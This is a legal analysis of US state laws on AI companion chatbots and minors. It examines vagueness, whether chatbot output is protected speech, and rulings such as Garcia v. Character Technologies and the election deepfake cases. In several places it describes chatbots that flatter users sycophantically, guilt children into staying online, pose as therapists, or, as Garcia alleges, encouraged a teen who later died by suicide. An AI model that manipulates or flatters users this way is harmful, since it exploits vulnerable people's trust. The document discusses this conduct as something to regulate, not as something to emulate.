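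An Ohio law requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before contracting with a child under 16. It covers sites that target children or that the operator can reasonably expect children to visit, and lists 11 factors that officials and courts may consider, such as music and animated characters. A trial judge found the law vague and contrary to the First Amendment. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), two of the three judges on a Sixth Circuit panel reversed that ruling, for different reasons.

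Judge Clay thought the law might be vague for some companies, partly because its list of factors is open-ended. But he applied a rule that a court should strike down a law as written only if it is vague in all its applications. TikTok and YouTube, which run special services for children under 13, could hardly doubt that children visit them. Judge Batchelder questioned whether that rule is still good law after the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Johnson v. United States*. In her view, "targets children" is ordinary English, and a vague list of factors doesn't matter if the standard it illustrates is clear. Judge Ritz dissented on free-speech grounds and didn't address vagueness.

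The disagreement between Clay and Batchelder matters a great deal for companion laws. Under Clay's rule, a ban on simulated loneliness should survive a facial challenge, because a chatbot that tells a known 14-year-old how lonely the night will be is an obvious violation. If the rule is no longer good law, an obvious violation may not be enough to save the ban. Despite Ohio's win, an appeals court said in August that the state couldn't enforce its law yet, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026).

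In *NetChoice v. Hilgers* (2026), a federal judge in Nebraska blocked the state's age checks and parental consent rule purely on free speech grounds, four days before they were due to take effect. The law covered sites without the addictive features that the state blamed for harming teenagers. It also exempted platforms that mainly offer career development opportunities, which the judge treated as a preference for one subject over others, such as politics and religion. An exemption that narrows a law can therefore create a speech problem. Oregon's exemption for chatbots that operate solely for education might face a similar argument.

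### Applying the test to chatbot terms

Washington bans "excessive praise" only when it is "designed to" foster attachment or prolong use. The words "designed to" make the ban harder to enforce, but they should help the state in a vagueness case. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court accepted a rule on items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, reasoning that "designed" refers to features the manufacturer chose. *Williams* also allows a law to depend on facts like a company's purpose.

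California's Adam's Law drops the purpose requirement and covers praise "disproportionate to the context". When a child has submitted an essay, a court can compare the praise with the work, much as the court in *Grayned* could compare noise with the normal school day. "I've never met anyone as special as you" is harder to judge because it isn't about a piece of work. Without a purpose to prove, the law is easier to enforce, but it may be harder to defend against a vagueness challenge.

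"Suggestive dialogue" looks weaker than either version. Washington uses it alongside sexually explicit content, so a court would probably limit it to sexual suggestion, but that doesn't settle how suggestive a reply must be to break the law. The word isn't obviously clearer than "indecent" was in *Reno*. A chatbot might explain a bawdy joke in *Romeo and Juliet* to a ninth grader, or help her write a story about a first kiss. A cautious company could block both, which is the kind of self-censorship the stricter test is meant to prevent.

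"Emotional dependence" could mean the chatbot's dependence or the child's. Oregon's law concerns a chatbot that simulates dependence, for example by writing "I can't cope without you," which a grader can look for in the text. A ban on making the child dependent would be much closer to the Arkansas laws, because the same friendly reply might create dependence in one child and bore another. To keep the phrase enforceable, a drafter should specify whose dependence it means.

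Researchers call a chatbot "sycophantic" when it flatters users or agrees with them too readily. The term alone would make a poor legal standard, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. A narrower rule could forbid a chatbot from abandoning a correct answer just because the user objects. A tester can check compliance with arithmetic problems. But the rule would not cover a chatbot that tells a teenager her plan to drop out of school is brilliant, which is probably closer to what worries legislators.

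### Do requirements have to be testable?

The Reason Foundation, which wanted objective, testable requirements, told Washington's legislators that the bill's vague terms would make compliance "a guessing game". It also warned that leaving regulators and courts to decide what the terms cover would produce inconsistent outcomes and encourage restrictions on harmless conversations. These complaints closely match the two concerns in *Grayned*.

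One reply is that courts enforce imprecise words all the time. Juries decide whether drivers took "reasonable" care, and prosecutors charge people with selling "obscene" material. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that a person's fate often depends on judging some matter of degree the same way a jury later will. Judge Batchelder made a similar point using the example of orders that tell convicted sex offenders to avoid places "frequented by minors". Several appeals courts have upheld such orders.

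The reply is right that a law doesn't need numbers, but courts have guidance on these older words that they lack on the new ones. A jury can compare a driver with other drivers. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court confined "obscene" to material that appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts in a patently offensive way sexual conduct defined by state law, and lacks serious value. Obscenity is also unprotected speech, so deterring a little too much of it does less harm. "Excessive praise" has no comparable body of decisions. Courts could build one, but the first companies sued would bear the expense of finding out what the law means.

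"Reasonable measures" doesn't solve the problem either. An engineer can't choose reasonable measures against suggestive dialogue without knowing what counts as suggestive.

Still, the foundation requires more than the Constitution does. The vagueness test requires only that a rule be understandable, and some understandable rules are nearly impossible to test from outside. For example, Nebraska bans "knowingly and intentionally" programming a chatbot to claim that it provides professional care. The law is fairly clear, but a tester who sees a chatbot make that claim can't tell whether anyone programmed it to.

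### What can cure vagueness

A mental-state requirement can help by protecting people who break a rule by accident. It helped Arkansas's provision on self-harm content. But Brooks gave "should have known" no credit, because it describes carelessness instead of actual knowledge. California's "knows, or has reason to know" didn't save "materially detrimental" either, because a company can't know it is breaking a rule if nobody can say what the rule prohibits.

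The knowledge requirements in the companion laws are also limited because they mostly concern the user's age. An operator may know that a user is 14 without knowing whether its chatbot's praise is excessive. Requiring knowledge of the praise itself would give operators more notice, but they rarely know about a particular reply before a child reads it, so many violations would go unpunished.

A closed list stops officials from inventing new violations. Clay worried that Ohio's list wasn't closed, so the attorney general could rely on factors that no company had predicted. Adam's Law does better by listing 14 kinds of output. But a closed list is only as clear as its items, and it lets companies use any tactic that the drafters forgot.

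Examples are easy to write and probably underused. A statute could specify that "Great work on that essay" is lawful and "You're the only person who understands me" isn't. This wouldn't decide the cases in between, but it would give every company some certainty and give a court obvious violations to point to in a facial challenge. The drafters should say whether the examples limit the ban or merely illustrate it, since companies will otherwise argue about that.

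Agency rules can supply detail that a legislature lacks the time or expertise to write. *Hoffman Estates* recognized that a village could narrow its ordinance through regulations. Washington's act doesn't authorize rules to clarify its terms, which now looks like a mistake. Copying another regulator's wording isn't enough by itself, but it helps more when the wording comes with decisions that explain it. Ohio took its factors almost directly from federal rules on children's privacy, but Clay answered that the state hadn't explained why the resemblance made the factors less vague.

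Courts can also save a law by reading it narrowly, if the text allows it. A state supreme court can settle what its state's law means, while a federal court usually has to predict what the state court would do. Arkansas didn't propose a narrower reading of its provision on features, and Brooks found none that would fit the text and make it constitutional. Washington's lawyers could propose a narrower reading of their law, for instance that "excessive praise" means praise unrelated to anything the child has said or done. A judge might think this strays too far from the words, but it would at least give courts a standard to apply.

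The remaining remedy for vague wording is a published test. Suppose a state released 1,000 scripted conversations in which a child says goodbye, along with grading instructions, and declared that an operator complies if its chatbot asks the child to stay during no more than five of the conversations. A company could run the test before launch and know whether it complied, unless its result was so close to the limit that chance could change the outcome. Enforcement would also be less arbitrary, because the attorney general couldn't apply a tougher standard to an unpopular company.

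The limit would have to be in the law or a binding rule. Ohio offered companies in "substantial compliance" 90 days to fix a violation, but Clay found this not very helpful because the law didn't define the phrase. If the grading instructions tell graders to count "excessive" praise without explaining the word, the test will be vague even if the statute isn't.

### Why a number doesn't settle the speech question

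The limit of five replies would tell an operator what to do, but the state would still have to justify restricting those replies. Raising the limit to fifty would allow more of them, but the state would still be discouraging the same message. Batchelder stressed that vagueness and free speech are different objections, because a perfectly clear law can restrict a great deal of protected speech. Arkansas's provision on self-harm content had roughly this problem.

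Precision may even help the challenger. Instead of arguing about what a vague law might cover, NetChoice could run the 1,000 conversations in a published test and show the judge harmless replies that count against the operator, such as "Wait, save your essay before you go!"

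## Whether AI outputs are protected speech and how strictly courts review bans

If a state barred a chatbot from telling a 14-year-old how lonely the night will be, a court would first ask whether that reply is speech under the First Amendment. If it is, the court would ask who has a right to it, since a chatbot has no constitutional rights. The right could belong to the company that built the chatbot, the user who prompted the reply, or anyone who wants to read it. The court would then decide how strictly to review the ban.

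If an AI's reply isn't speech, the state generally needs only a rational basis for its ban, and protecting children would easily be enough. States usually lose if the reply is protected speech and the court applies strict scrutiny. In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* noted that courts had not yet given definitive guidance.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

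Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarizes her allegations. Setzer began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and up. One of its characters presented itself as a "licensed CBT therapist", but he talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. One of these asked him to stay faithful to her and ignore other women's romantic interest. In their last exchange, she asked him to "come home" to her as soon as possible, and he died soon afterwards.

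The defendants, who included Google, argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway agreed that the chatbot's developer could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots to video game characters and social media. Conway wanted them to explain the similarity, and thought they had failed to say "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

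Conway was deciding only whether the suit could go forward if Garcia's allegations were true. She left the defendants free to make a better argument later, and other courts don't have to follow her. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that she made a basic error. Stringing words together is speech, he says, so the real question was who was speaking. He suspects that the defendants preferred not to answer it. A company that claims to publish its chatbot's replies may find it harder to deny responsibility when one of them defames somebody.

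The defendants never had to improve their argument, because in January 2026 they agreed in principle to settle this case and several similar ones, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

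### Other cases that came close

Two days before the ruling in *Garcia*, a Georgia judge decided *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which ChatGPT had falsely called a radio host an embezzler. *The Listener’s First Amendment* explains that OpenAI won on three grounds: the statement had no defamatory meaning, the host couldn't prove fault, and he couldn't recover damages. One of the fault standards the judge applied, actual malice, comes from the First Amendment. She therefore treated the output much like a publisher's statement but never decided whether it was protected speech. In July 2026, Google failed to escape a defamation suit over AI output, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

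xAI's challenge to Minnesota's nudification ban hasn't produced an answer yet either. On September 4, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continues, but Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that he did not settle the First Amendment question. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), the judge thought a company that feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner. The state had enacted the ban on May 7, and xAI sued on July 27, five days before it took effect.

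Rulings on political deepfakes are only partly relevant, because a person chooses to make and post the video. A suit over a shooting at Florida State University may be more useful. The widow of one victim claims ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she is contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defense.

### What Moody decided and left open

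The closest Supreme Court precedent on algorithms is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws limiting how social media platforms moderate posts. The majority reasoned that a platform makes expressive choices when it uses its own standards to select and order posts, much as a newspaper editor does. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered.

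The majority said it was not ruling on feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior and apply no content standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in a concurrence excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. She wrote that the First Amendment protects people's decision to remove posts that promote a candidate, even when an algorithm does most of the deleting. She was less sure about a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts are hateful.

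In *Garcia*, Conway drew on Barrett's concurrence. Goldman calls it a "slender reed" because a concurrence isn't law, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes Conway's use of it. They are right that Barrett only asked a question, but it fits chatbots rather well, because a chatbot's developer sets general standards and the model then determines the wording.

How a company trained its chatbot may therefore matter. A company that writes detailed guidelines on how its chatbot should treat lonely users, and trains the model to follow them, resembles the platforms in *Moody*. One that simply trains its model to write whatever keeps people talking should have a weaker claim to protection, because the model's replies look more like the feeds that the majority set aside. This would suit legislators, who worry most about chatbots built to hold users' attention.

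Lower courts have read *Moody* differently. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose refused to dismiss claims against several big technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is critical of the ruling, describes it as protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. By contrast, DLA Piper (2026) reports that in February a Virginia court built on *Moody* when it blocked daily time limits on minors' social media use. Courts can therefore block a time limit even if it doesn't mention the content of any speech.

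### Protection through developers and users

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson made an early argument that free speech rights protect AI output. They relied partly on the rights of the companies that create AI programs, but more on users' rights to read the output and use it in their own speech.

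In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) uses *Moody* to support the developers' side, arguing that a company makes protected choices when it selects training data, sets alignment goals and designs guardrails. Two digital-rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, made a similar argument in a brief in *Garcia*, and EFF warns that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. The free-speech group FIRE also urged an appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025).

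It is hard to treat a chatbot's reply as the company's speech when nobody at the company chose that particular reply. If a company's guidelines forbid its chatbot to make children feel guilty, and the chatbot does so anyway because of randomness in how it generates text, the company can hardly describe the reply as its message. A company that instructed its chatbot to sound needy has a better claim that the reply is its speech. But under Washington's law, that instruction would also help the state prove a violation, because it is evidence that the flattery or guilt was "designed to" keep the child online.

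Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, thinks there is no need to find a human speaker. He points out that courts protect corporate speech, anonymous speech, recipes and instruction manuals, and that they focus on whether the expression communicates something. He also relies on listeners' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad. On this view, a tenant who asks a chatbot about her legal rights suffers a constitutional injury if the state blocks the answer.

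This argument is strong for the tenant but weaker for a child who says goodnight, because she asked for nothing and signaled that she wanted the conversation to end. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Court upheld a law that let people order companies to stop mailing them advertisements they considered sexually provocative. Courts might be similarly sympathetic to a clause that applies only after a user tries to leave, because it protects a listener's choice to stop listening. Oregon's version should benefit most, since it covers "unsolicited" messages. The comparison is imperfect because each householder in *Rowan* had to ask for the protection, whereas the chatbot laws apply automatically.

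### The argument that nobody is speaking

Peter Salib, a law professor, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that developers build a language model to be able to produce almost any statement, including ones they disagree with or have never considered, so they aren't communicating the sentences it produces. A user who asks a question because he doesn't know the answer isn't communicating that answer either. Salib thinks listeners' rights can't protect the output, because those rights depend on somebody speaking.

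Garcia's lawyers similarly argued that speech requires an intention to convey a message and that language models "have no intentions in the sense that humans do", according to the National Constitution Center. Matthew Bergman, one of the lawyers suing Character.AI, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) that a chatbot works by statistical correlation and that, once designed, "it's on its own".

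The Supreme Court's cases on listeners offer some support for this. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), which protected consumers' access to drug prices, the Court explained that freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker. The pharmacists and the foreign authors in *Lamont* were all willing speakers. Lyons replies with *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Court protected video games even though players help determine what happens. But people usually wrote the dialogue in those games, so the case doesn't settle whether dialogue written by a model is protected.

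The main objection to Salib's position is that it would allow far too much regulation. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that if outputs have no protection, a state could require chatbots to recognize only two genders. A court could try to avoid this by holding that outputs aren't speech but that a state still can't regulate them to suppress an idea. That would probably be better than no protection, but judges would have to examine legislators' motives, which are often mixed and hard to prove.

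The theory also treats identical replies differently. If an operator instructs the chatbot to answer every goodbye with "Please don't go, I'll be lonely," somebody plainly intends that message. If the model generates the same sentence without that instruction, perhaps nobody does. Only the deliberate version would be protected, even though a child would read the same words in both cases. Many judges might find that result hard to accept.

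### Outputs as product features

The remaining approach is to treat a harmful chatbot as a defective product. Conway let Garcia's product claims proceed where they arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not where they arose from the ideas and expressions within it. This distinction is attractive because it lets a court consider safety without deciding whether every sentence is protected speech.

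Goldman considers the distinction "completely nonsensical". He sees app design as a form of expression and thinks nobody can explain why a feature is defective without discussing the app's content. He also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks if the state can't constitutionally require them. That last argument is much weaker now that the Supreme Court has upheld age checks for pornographic websites, in June 2025. The Ninth Circuit's refusal to block California's age-estimation rule also weakens it.

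His other objection is stronger against some features than others. A court can assess an age check without reading any conversations, and it can probably do the same for a setting that sends children messages after midnight. But it can identify flattery as a "defect" only by reading what the AI said. New York's ban on "unsafe" features depends on outputs of this kind, so the label alone shouldn't exempt the law from review as a speech restriction.

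In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) argues for applying strict scrutiny to Garcia's claim because she alleged that the chatbot's words contributed to her son's death. He compares it with *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, in which an appeals court treated computer code as speech but applied intermediate scrutiny to a ban on code that unlocked DVDs, because the law concerned what the code did. Under strict scrutiny, Lyons expects that Garcia's claim would probably have failed.

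### Ways to avoid strict scrutiny

If courts treat AI outputs as speech, a ban that depends on their content will ordinarily face strict scrutiny. A state can argue for a less demanding standard on several grounds.

| Argument for milder review | What the state has to establish | Chatbot rules that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The speech is unprotected | The output is obscenity, fraud, defamation, incitement or a true threat | Obscene images; false claims made to get a user's money |
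| The material is obscene for minors | It is sexual, patently offensive for minors and without serious value for them | Bans on explicit sexual content for children |
| The speech is commercial | It is misleading, or the rule directly serves a substantial interest and isn't broader than necessary | Bans on advertising an AI as a therapist or pressuring users to buy |
| The law regulates conduct | An important interest unrelated to the message, with little extra burden on speech | Age checks; bans on discriminatory hiring |

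The rules on sexual content are the easiest to defend in court. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. States have long been able to keep such material from children even when adults have a right to it. The Court therefore treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny.

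*Paxton* should help California defend SB 243, its older and narrower law, though some of what SB 243 covers may not be legally obscene for minors. Washington's term "suggestive dialogue" covers much more, since innuendo need not be patently offensive. Adam's Law raises another problem because its rule against romantic interest can also apply to conversations with adults. Adults have a right to read love stories, most of which are not obscene even for a 14-year-old.

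A state that restricts minors' access to nonsexual material must satisfy *Brown*. California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, and the Court refused to create a new category of unprotected speech for violent material directed at minors. It applied strict scrutiny and found California's evidence insufficient. The state's studies showed correlation at best, and one of its experts conceded that Bugs Bunny cartoons had similar effects.

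A ban on simulated loneliness faces the same objection. Volokh told Bloomberg Government that "most great literature is designed to be emotionally manipulative", citing *Romeo and Juliet*. This seems persuasive against a law that restricts sad stories, but less so against a rule on how chatbots respond to goodbyes, because a play can't notice that a particular child has stopped reading and ask her to stay. Bergman finds it repugnant to suggest that minors have a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator". That is an extreme case, though, and bans on the milder replies on legislators' lists will need separate evidence. A state that relies on the difference between chatbots and books should be able to show that this difference affects children.

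For some manipulative replies, a state may do better to argue that they are commercial speech. Washington covers purchases "framed as necessary" to the relationship, and a chatbot that asks a child to buy it a virtual gift is proposing a sale. A plea to keep chatting is less obviously commercial, but a subscription app earns money when its users stay, so a state could argue that the plea promotes the product. A message like "I'll be lonely" sent just before a free trial ends would be a particularly good example.

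In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, so a statement doesn't lose protection just because it is false. States can still prohibit misleading advertising, such as an ad that describes a chatbot as a licensed therapist. It would be much harder to justify banning a character who claims to be a doctor in a story that an adult asked for. Goldman thinks the therapist characters in *Garcia* looked more like gameplay than marketing for licensed services, although a distressed 14-year-old might not have seen the difference.

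### What Chiles means for bans on AI therapists

The Supreme Court made it harder for states to regulate AI therapy as professional conduct when it decided *Chiles v. Salazar* on March 31, 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor who offers only talk therapy, challenged Colorado's ban on therapy that aims to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, known as conversion therapy. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) explains that the Court voted 8-1 to reject the argument that the law regulated conduct and burdened speech only incidentally. The Court held that the ban, as applied to her, restricted speech based on content and viewpoint. It sent the case back for strict scrutiny and, according to SCOTUSblog, strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

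Tennessee's ban on presenting an AI as a qualified mental health professional should survive *Chiles* fairly easily. The ban restricts a factual claim about who is providing a service, and that issue didn't arise in *Chiles* because the plaintiff was licensed. The Free Speech Center at MTSU notes that the majority recognized fraud as one of the exceptions to its usual suspicion of content-based laws.

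A ban on the therapy itself is more open to challenge. Adam's Law covers a chatbot's attempts to diagnose or treat a child, and a court would have to read the chatbot's words to tell treatment from ordinary sympathy. After *Chiles*, California can't avoid the First Amendment just by calling those words treatment. But Adam's Law doesn't favor one kind of advice over another. Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026) reports that Justices Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor, who joined the majority, thought a more viewpoint-neutral law might raise a tougher question. California could also argue that a chatbot, unlike Chiles, has no license and no training that a state board has checked.

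Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent that the decision could have a broader effect and make speech-only therapies "effectively unregulatable", as quoted by CAFE. If she is right about human counselors, states will struggle to justify banning software that gives the same advice. They would probably do better to require companies to show evidence that an AI therapy product works before selling it, although challengers would call that a restriction on speech too.

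*Chiles* could also affect rules unrelated to therapy. Adam's Law covers a chatbot that discourages a child from taking breaks, but not one that encourages breaks. A company could argue that California restricts one view about breaks and allows the other. The state's best answer may be that a message that keeps a customer using the product is closer to a sales pitch than to an opinion about screen time. No court has considered either argument about this clause.

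### Colorado's discrimination law

A dispute over Colorado's SB 24-205 raised the question whether a state that bans discrimination by AI is also dictating the views expressed in a model's outputs. The law required developers and deployers to take steps to prevent discrimination by systems used for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on April 9, 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg. The company objected that the law would force it to adjust Grok's outputs to match the state's views.

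The federal government joined the suit, though its own claim rested on equal protection. The Justice Department pointed out that the law exempted discriminatory algorithms meant to advance "diversity" or "redress historic discrimination". One of its officials said that laws like Colorado's force AI models "to produce false results or promote ideological bias". The state then backed down, at least temporarily. Cole, in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law*, reports that Colorado's attorney general agreed to stop enforcing the law, which was due to take effect on June 30. The judge approved the freeze and suspended the deadlines in the case, so xAI got relief without a ruling on its speech claim. (xAI's separate suit over California's training-data law concerns compelled disclosure, not outputs.)

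Colorado had a reasonable answer to that claim. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". Such a law still regulates hiring, even though it affects the sign. Likewise, when a bank uses a model's score to refuse a mortgage, the state is regulating the refusal. The model can still output the opinion that affirmative action is unfair when users ask.

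The exemption for diversity weakens this answer because it treats two discriminatory algorithms differently depending on the goal behind them. A challenger can therefore argue that the state is favoring one viewpoint. Colorado might reply that the goal of a hiring program isn't a message, but it wouldn't need that argument without the exemption.

The same model may rank job applicants for one customer and discuss politics with another, so retraining it to reduce bias in its rankings may also change its political answers. A developer could largely avoid this by correcting the scores in the hiring product and leaving the chatbot alone. A law that allows that kind of fix is easier to defend than one that requires changes to the underlying model.

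## What the political deepfake cases say about fitting a ban to its harm

A state that can't avoid strict scrutiny has to show that its ban fits the harm. Judges have said little about how this applies to chatbots, but they have ruled repeatedly on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings of candidates. *The Right to Lie with AI?* (Stewart and Littau, 2026) counts 20 states with laws against them. Federal courts have blocked the laws in California, Hawaii and Montana, at least for the people who sued.

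Most of these laws punish whoever spreads the deepfake, while a behavioral ban applies to the company whose system produces it. Hawaii exempted the makers of AI tools. A judge would still ask many of the same questions about a ban on chatbot replies.

### How courts test the fit

The state begins by naming a compelling interest and offering evidence that the harm is real. This step was easy in the deepfake cases. In *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. The state's examples included robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary.

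The court then compares the law with the harm. A law against deceiving voters is too broad if it also covers jokes that deceive nobody. It can also be too narrow. If it bans some deceptive videos but permits others that are just as misleading, a judge may doubt that deception was the state's real concern.

The state also has to explain why it couldn't protect voters by less restrictive means, such as correcting the lie, requiring a label or enforcing existing laws. Mendez relied on *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), in which the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to buffer zones around abortion clinics and required the government to show that the alternatives would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier". A state may therefore need this kind of evidence even if it persuades a court to apply intermediate rather than strict scrutiny to its chatbot law.

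### The laws and the rulings

| Law | Forbidden content | Mental state | Main exceptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in an election | Knowing falsehood, as the state described it | Satire and candidates' fakes of themselves, if labeled | Struck down for the plaintiffs, August 2025: viewpoint bias, poor tailoring, vagueness |
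| Hawaii Act 191 | Realistic digital fakes that support or oppose a candidate or ballot issue | Reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Labeled fakes; most broadcasters and platforms; makers of AI tools | Struck down, January 2026: poor tailoring, overbreadth, vagueness |
| Montana SB 25 | Paid or sponsored fakes of a candidate or party | Intent to injure a reputation or otherwise deceive a voter; knew or should have known it was a deepfake | Labeled fakes; satire; news; online platforms | Blocked for the plaintiffs, September 2026: viewpoint bias, poor tailoring |
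| Minnesota's deepfake law | Fakes that would fool a reasonable person, made public without the depicted person's consent | Knew or should have known it was a deepfake, and intended to injure a candidate or influence an election | None for satire | Injunction denied for delay; constitutionality undecided |

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, sued over California's act. He had posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice criticized her. The act covered fakes that could hurt a candidate but not fakes that could help one, so a fake video of a candidate saving a child from a river would have been lawful even if it fooled voters. Mendez considered this viewpoint discrimination. His reasoning would help a company that challenges the one-sided rule on breaks in Adam's Law.

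California pointed to its exception for satire, but the exception required a label so large that it would often have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke". When the state offered to drop the size rule, he replied that California would then be requiring labels on jokes but not on more harmful fakes. That objection makes sense only because he had already rejected the ban on those fakes.

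The state also seemed unsure what its act covered. In 2024 it argued that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real, but at a later hearing its lawyer took no position on whether the act applied to the video.

On its face, Hawaii's act treated praise and criticism alike. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park expected it to work against criticism in practice, because candidates don't sue over fakes that win them votes. The act covered anything made with "digital technology", a term the legislature hadn't defined, and the state's lawyer conceded that a private message to one person could violate it. One plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post an AI image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels."

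Park thought Hawaii could answer fakes with facts, teach people to recognize them, or enforce its existing laws on election fraud and defamation. The state's expert agreed that better media literacy helps people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would take more resources than a ban. The state had also conceded that much of what the act restricted was already defamation, but it offered no evidence that defamation law was inadequate.

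The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025) avoids some of these mistakes. It exempts satire without requiring a label, and it applies only in the 60 days before voting starts. But a third violation can bring two years in prison, and satirists can still be investigated despite the exemption. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), written by the plaintiffs' lawyers, a political committee mailed voters AI images of candidates holding pride flags and of one candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump. Three candidates filed complaints, and the state's election regulator opened an investigation.

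On August 20, the day before a federal court hearing, the regulator decided that the mailers were satire, according to the lawyers' announcement, *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2026). The primary was already over. An exemption does little to protect satirists if officials take four months to apply it.

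On September 16, Judge Susan Watters blocked enforcement of the act against the committee and its treasurer. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* explains that she found the act content-based and viewpoint-based, and not narrowly tailored to the state's compelling interest in elections. The viewpoint problem probably comes from the definition of a deepfake, which requires an intent to injure a reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter". The reputation wording singles out damaging fakes, even though the rest of the phrase could cover flattering ones.

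*Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the order lets the committee run the ads it had planned for the general election. The order doesn't protect anyone else in Montana, and Mendez's order on AB 2839 has the same limit. If a court ruled this way on a chatbot law, competitors of the company or trade group that sued would still have to comply.

Minnesota's law has no exception for satire, and a state or local candidate who breaks it forfeits the nomination or office. The law has survived so far on procedural grounds. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) held for the Eighth Circuit that Kohls couldn't sue, because he labels his videos as parody and a labeled parody isn't a deepfake under the law. Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared the Harris video without a label, could sue. But she had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction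 against a law she had voted for, and the court denied the injunction because of the delay. A judge later used similar reasoning when he declined to block the state's nudification ban.

In a petition for rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" appeared in the video's title, not in the video, while the statute depends only on how realistic the video is. The objection has some force, because a label in the title can be lost when a video is reposted. Elon Musk reposted the Harris video without saying it was a parody, and Franson shared his post. The same video was therefore lawful on Kohls's channel but arguably criminal when Franson shared it, so nobody could tell from the video alone whether it broke the law.

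Musk's company X is also challenging the Minnesota law. In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X couldn't pursue one of its claims because it hadn't shown that it ever spreads deepfakes to influence an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state has since asked the court to dismiss X's amended challenge, arguing that the company still hasn't shown a credible threat of prosecution. None of these rulings decides whether the law is constitutional.

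### Lies that a state can punish

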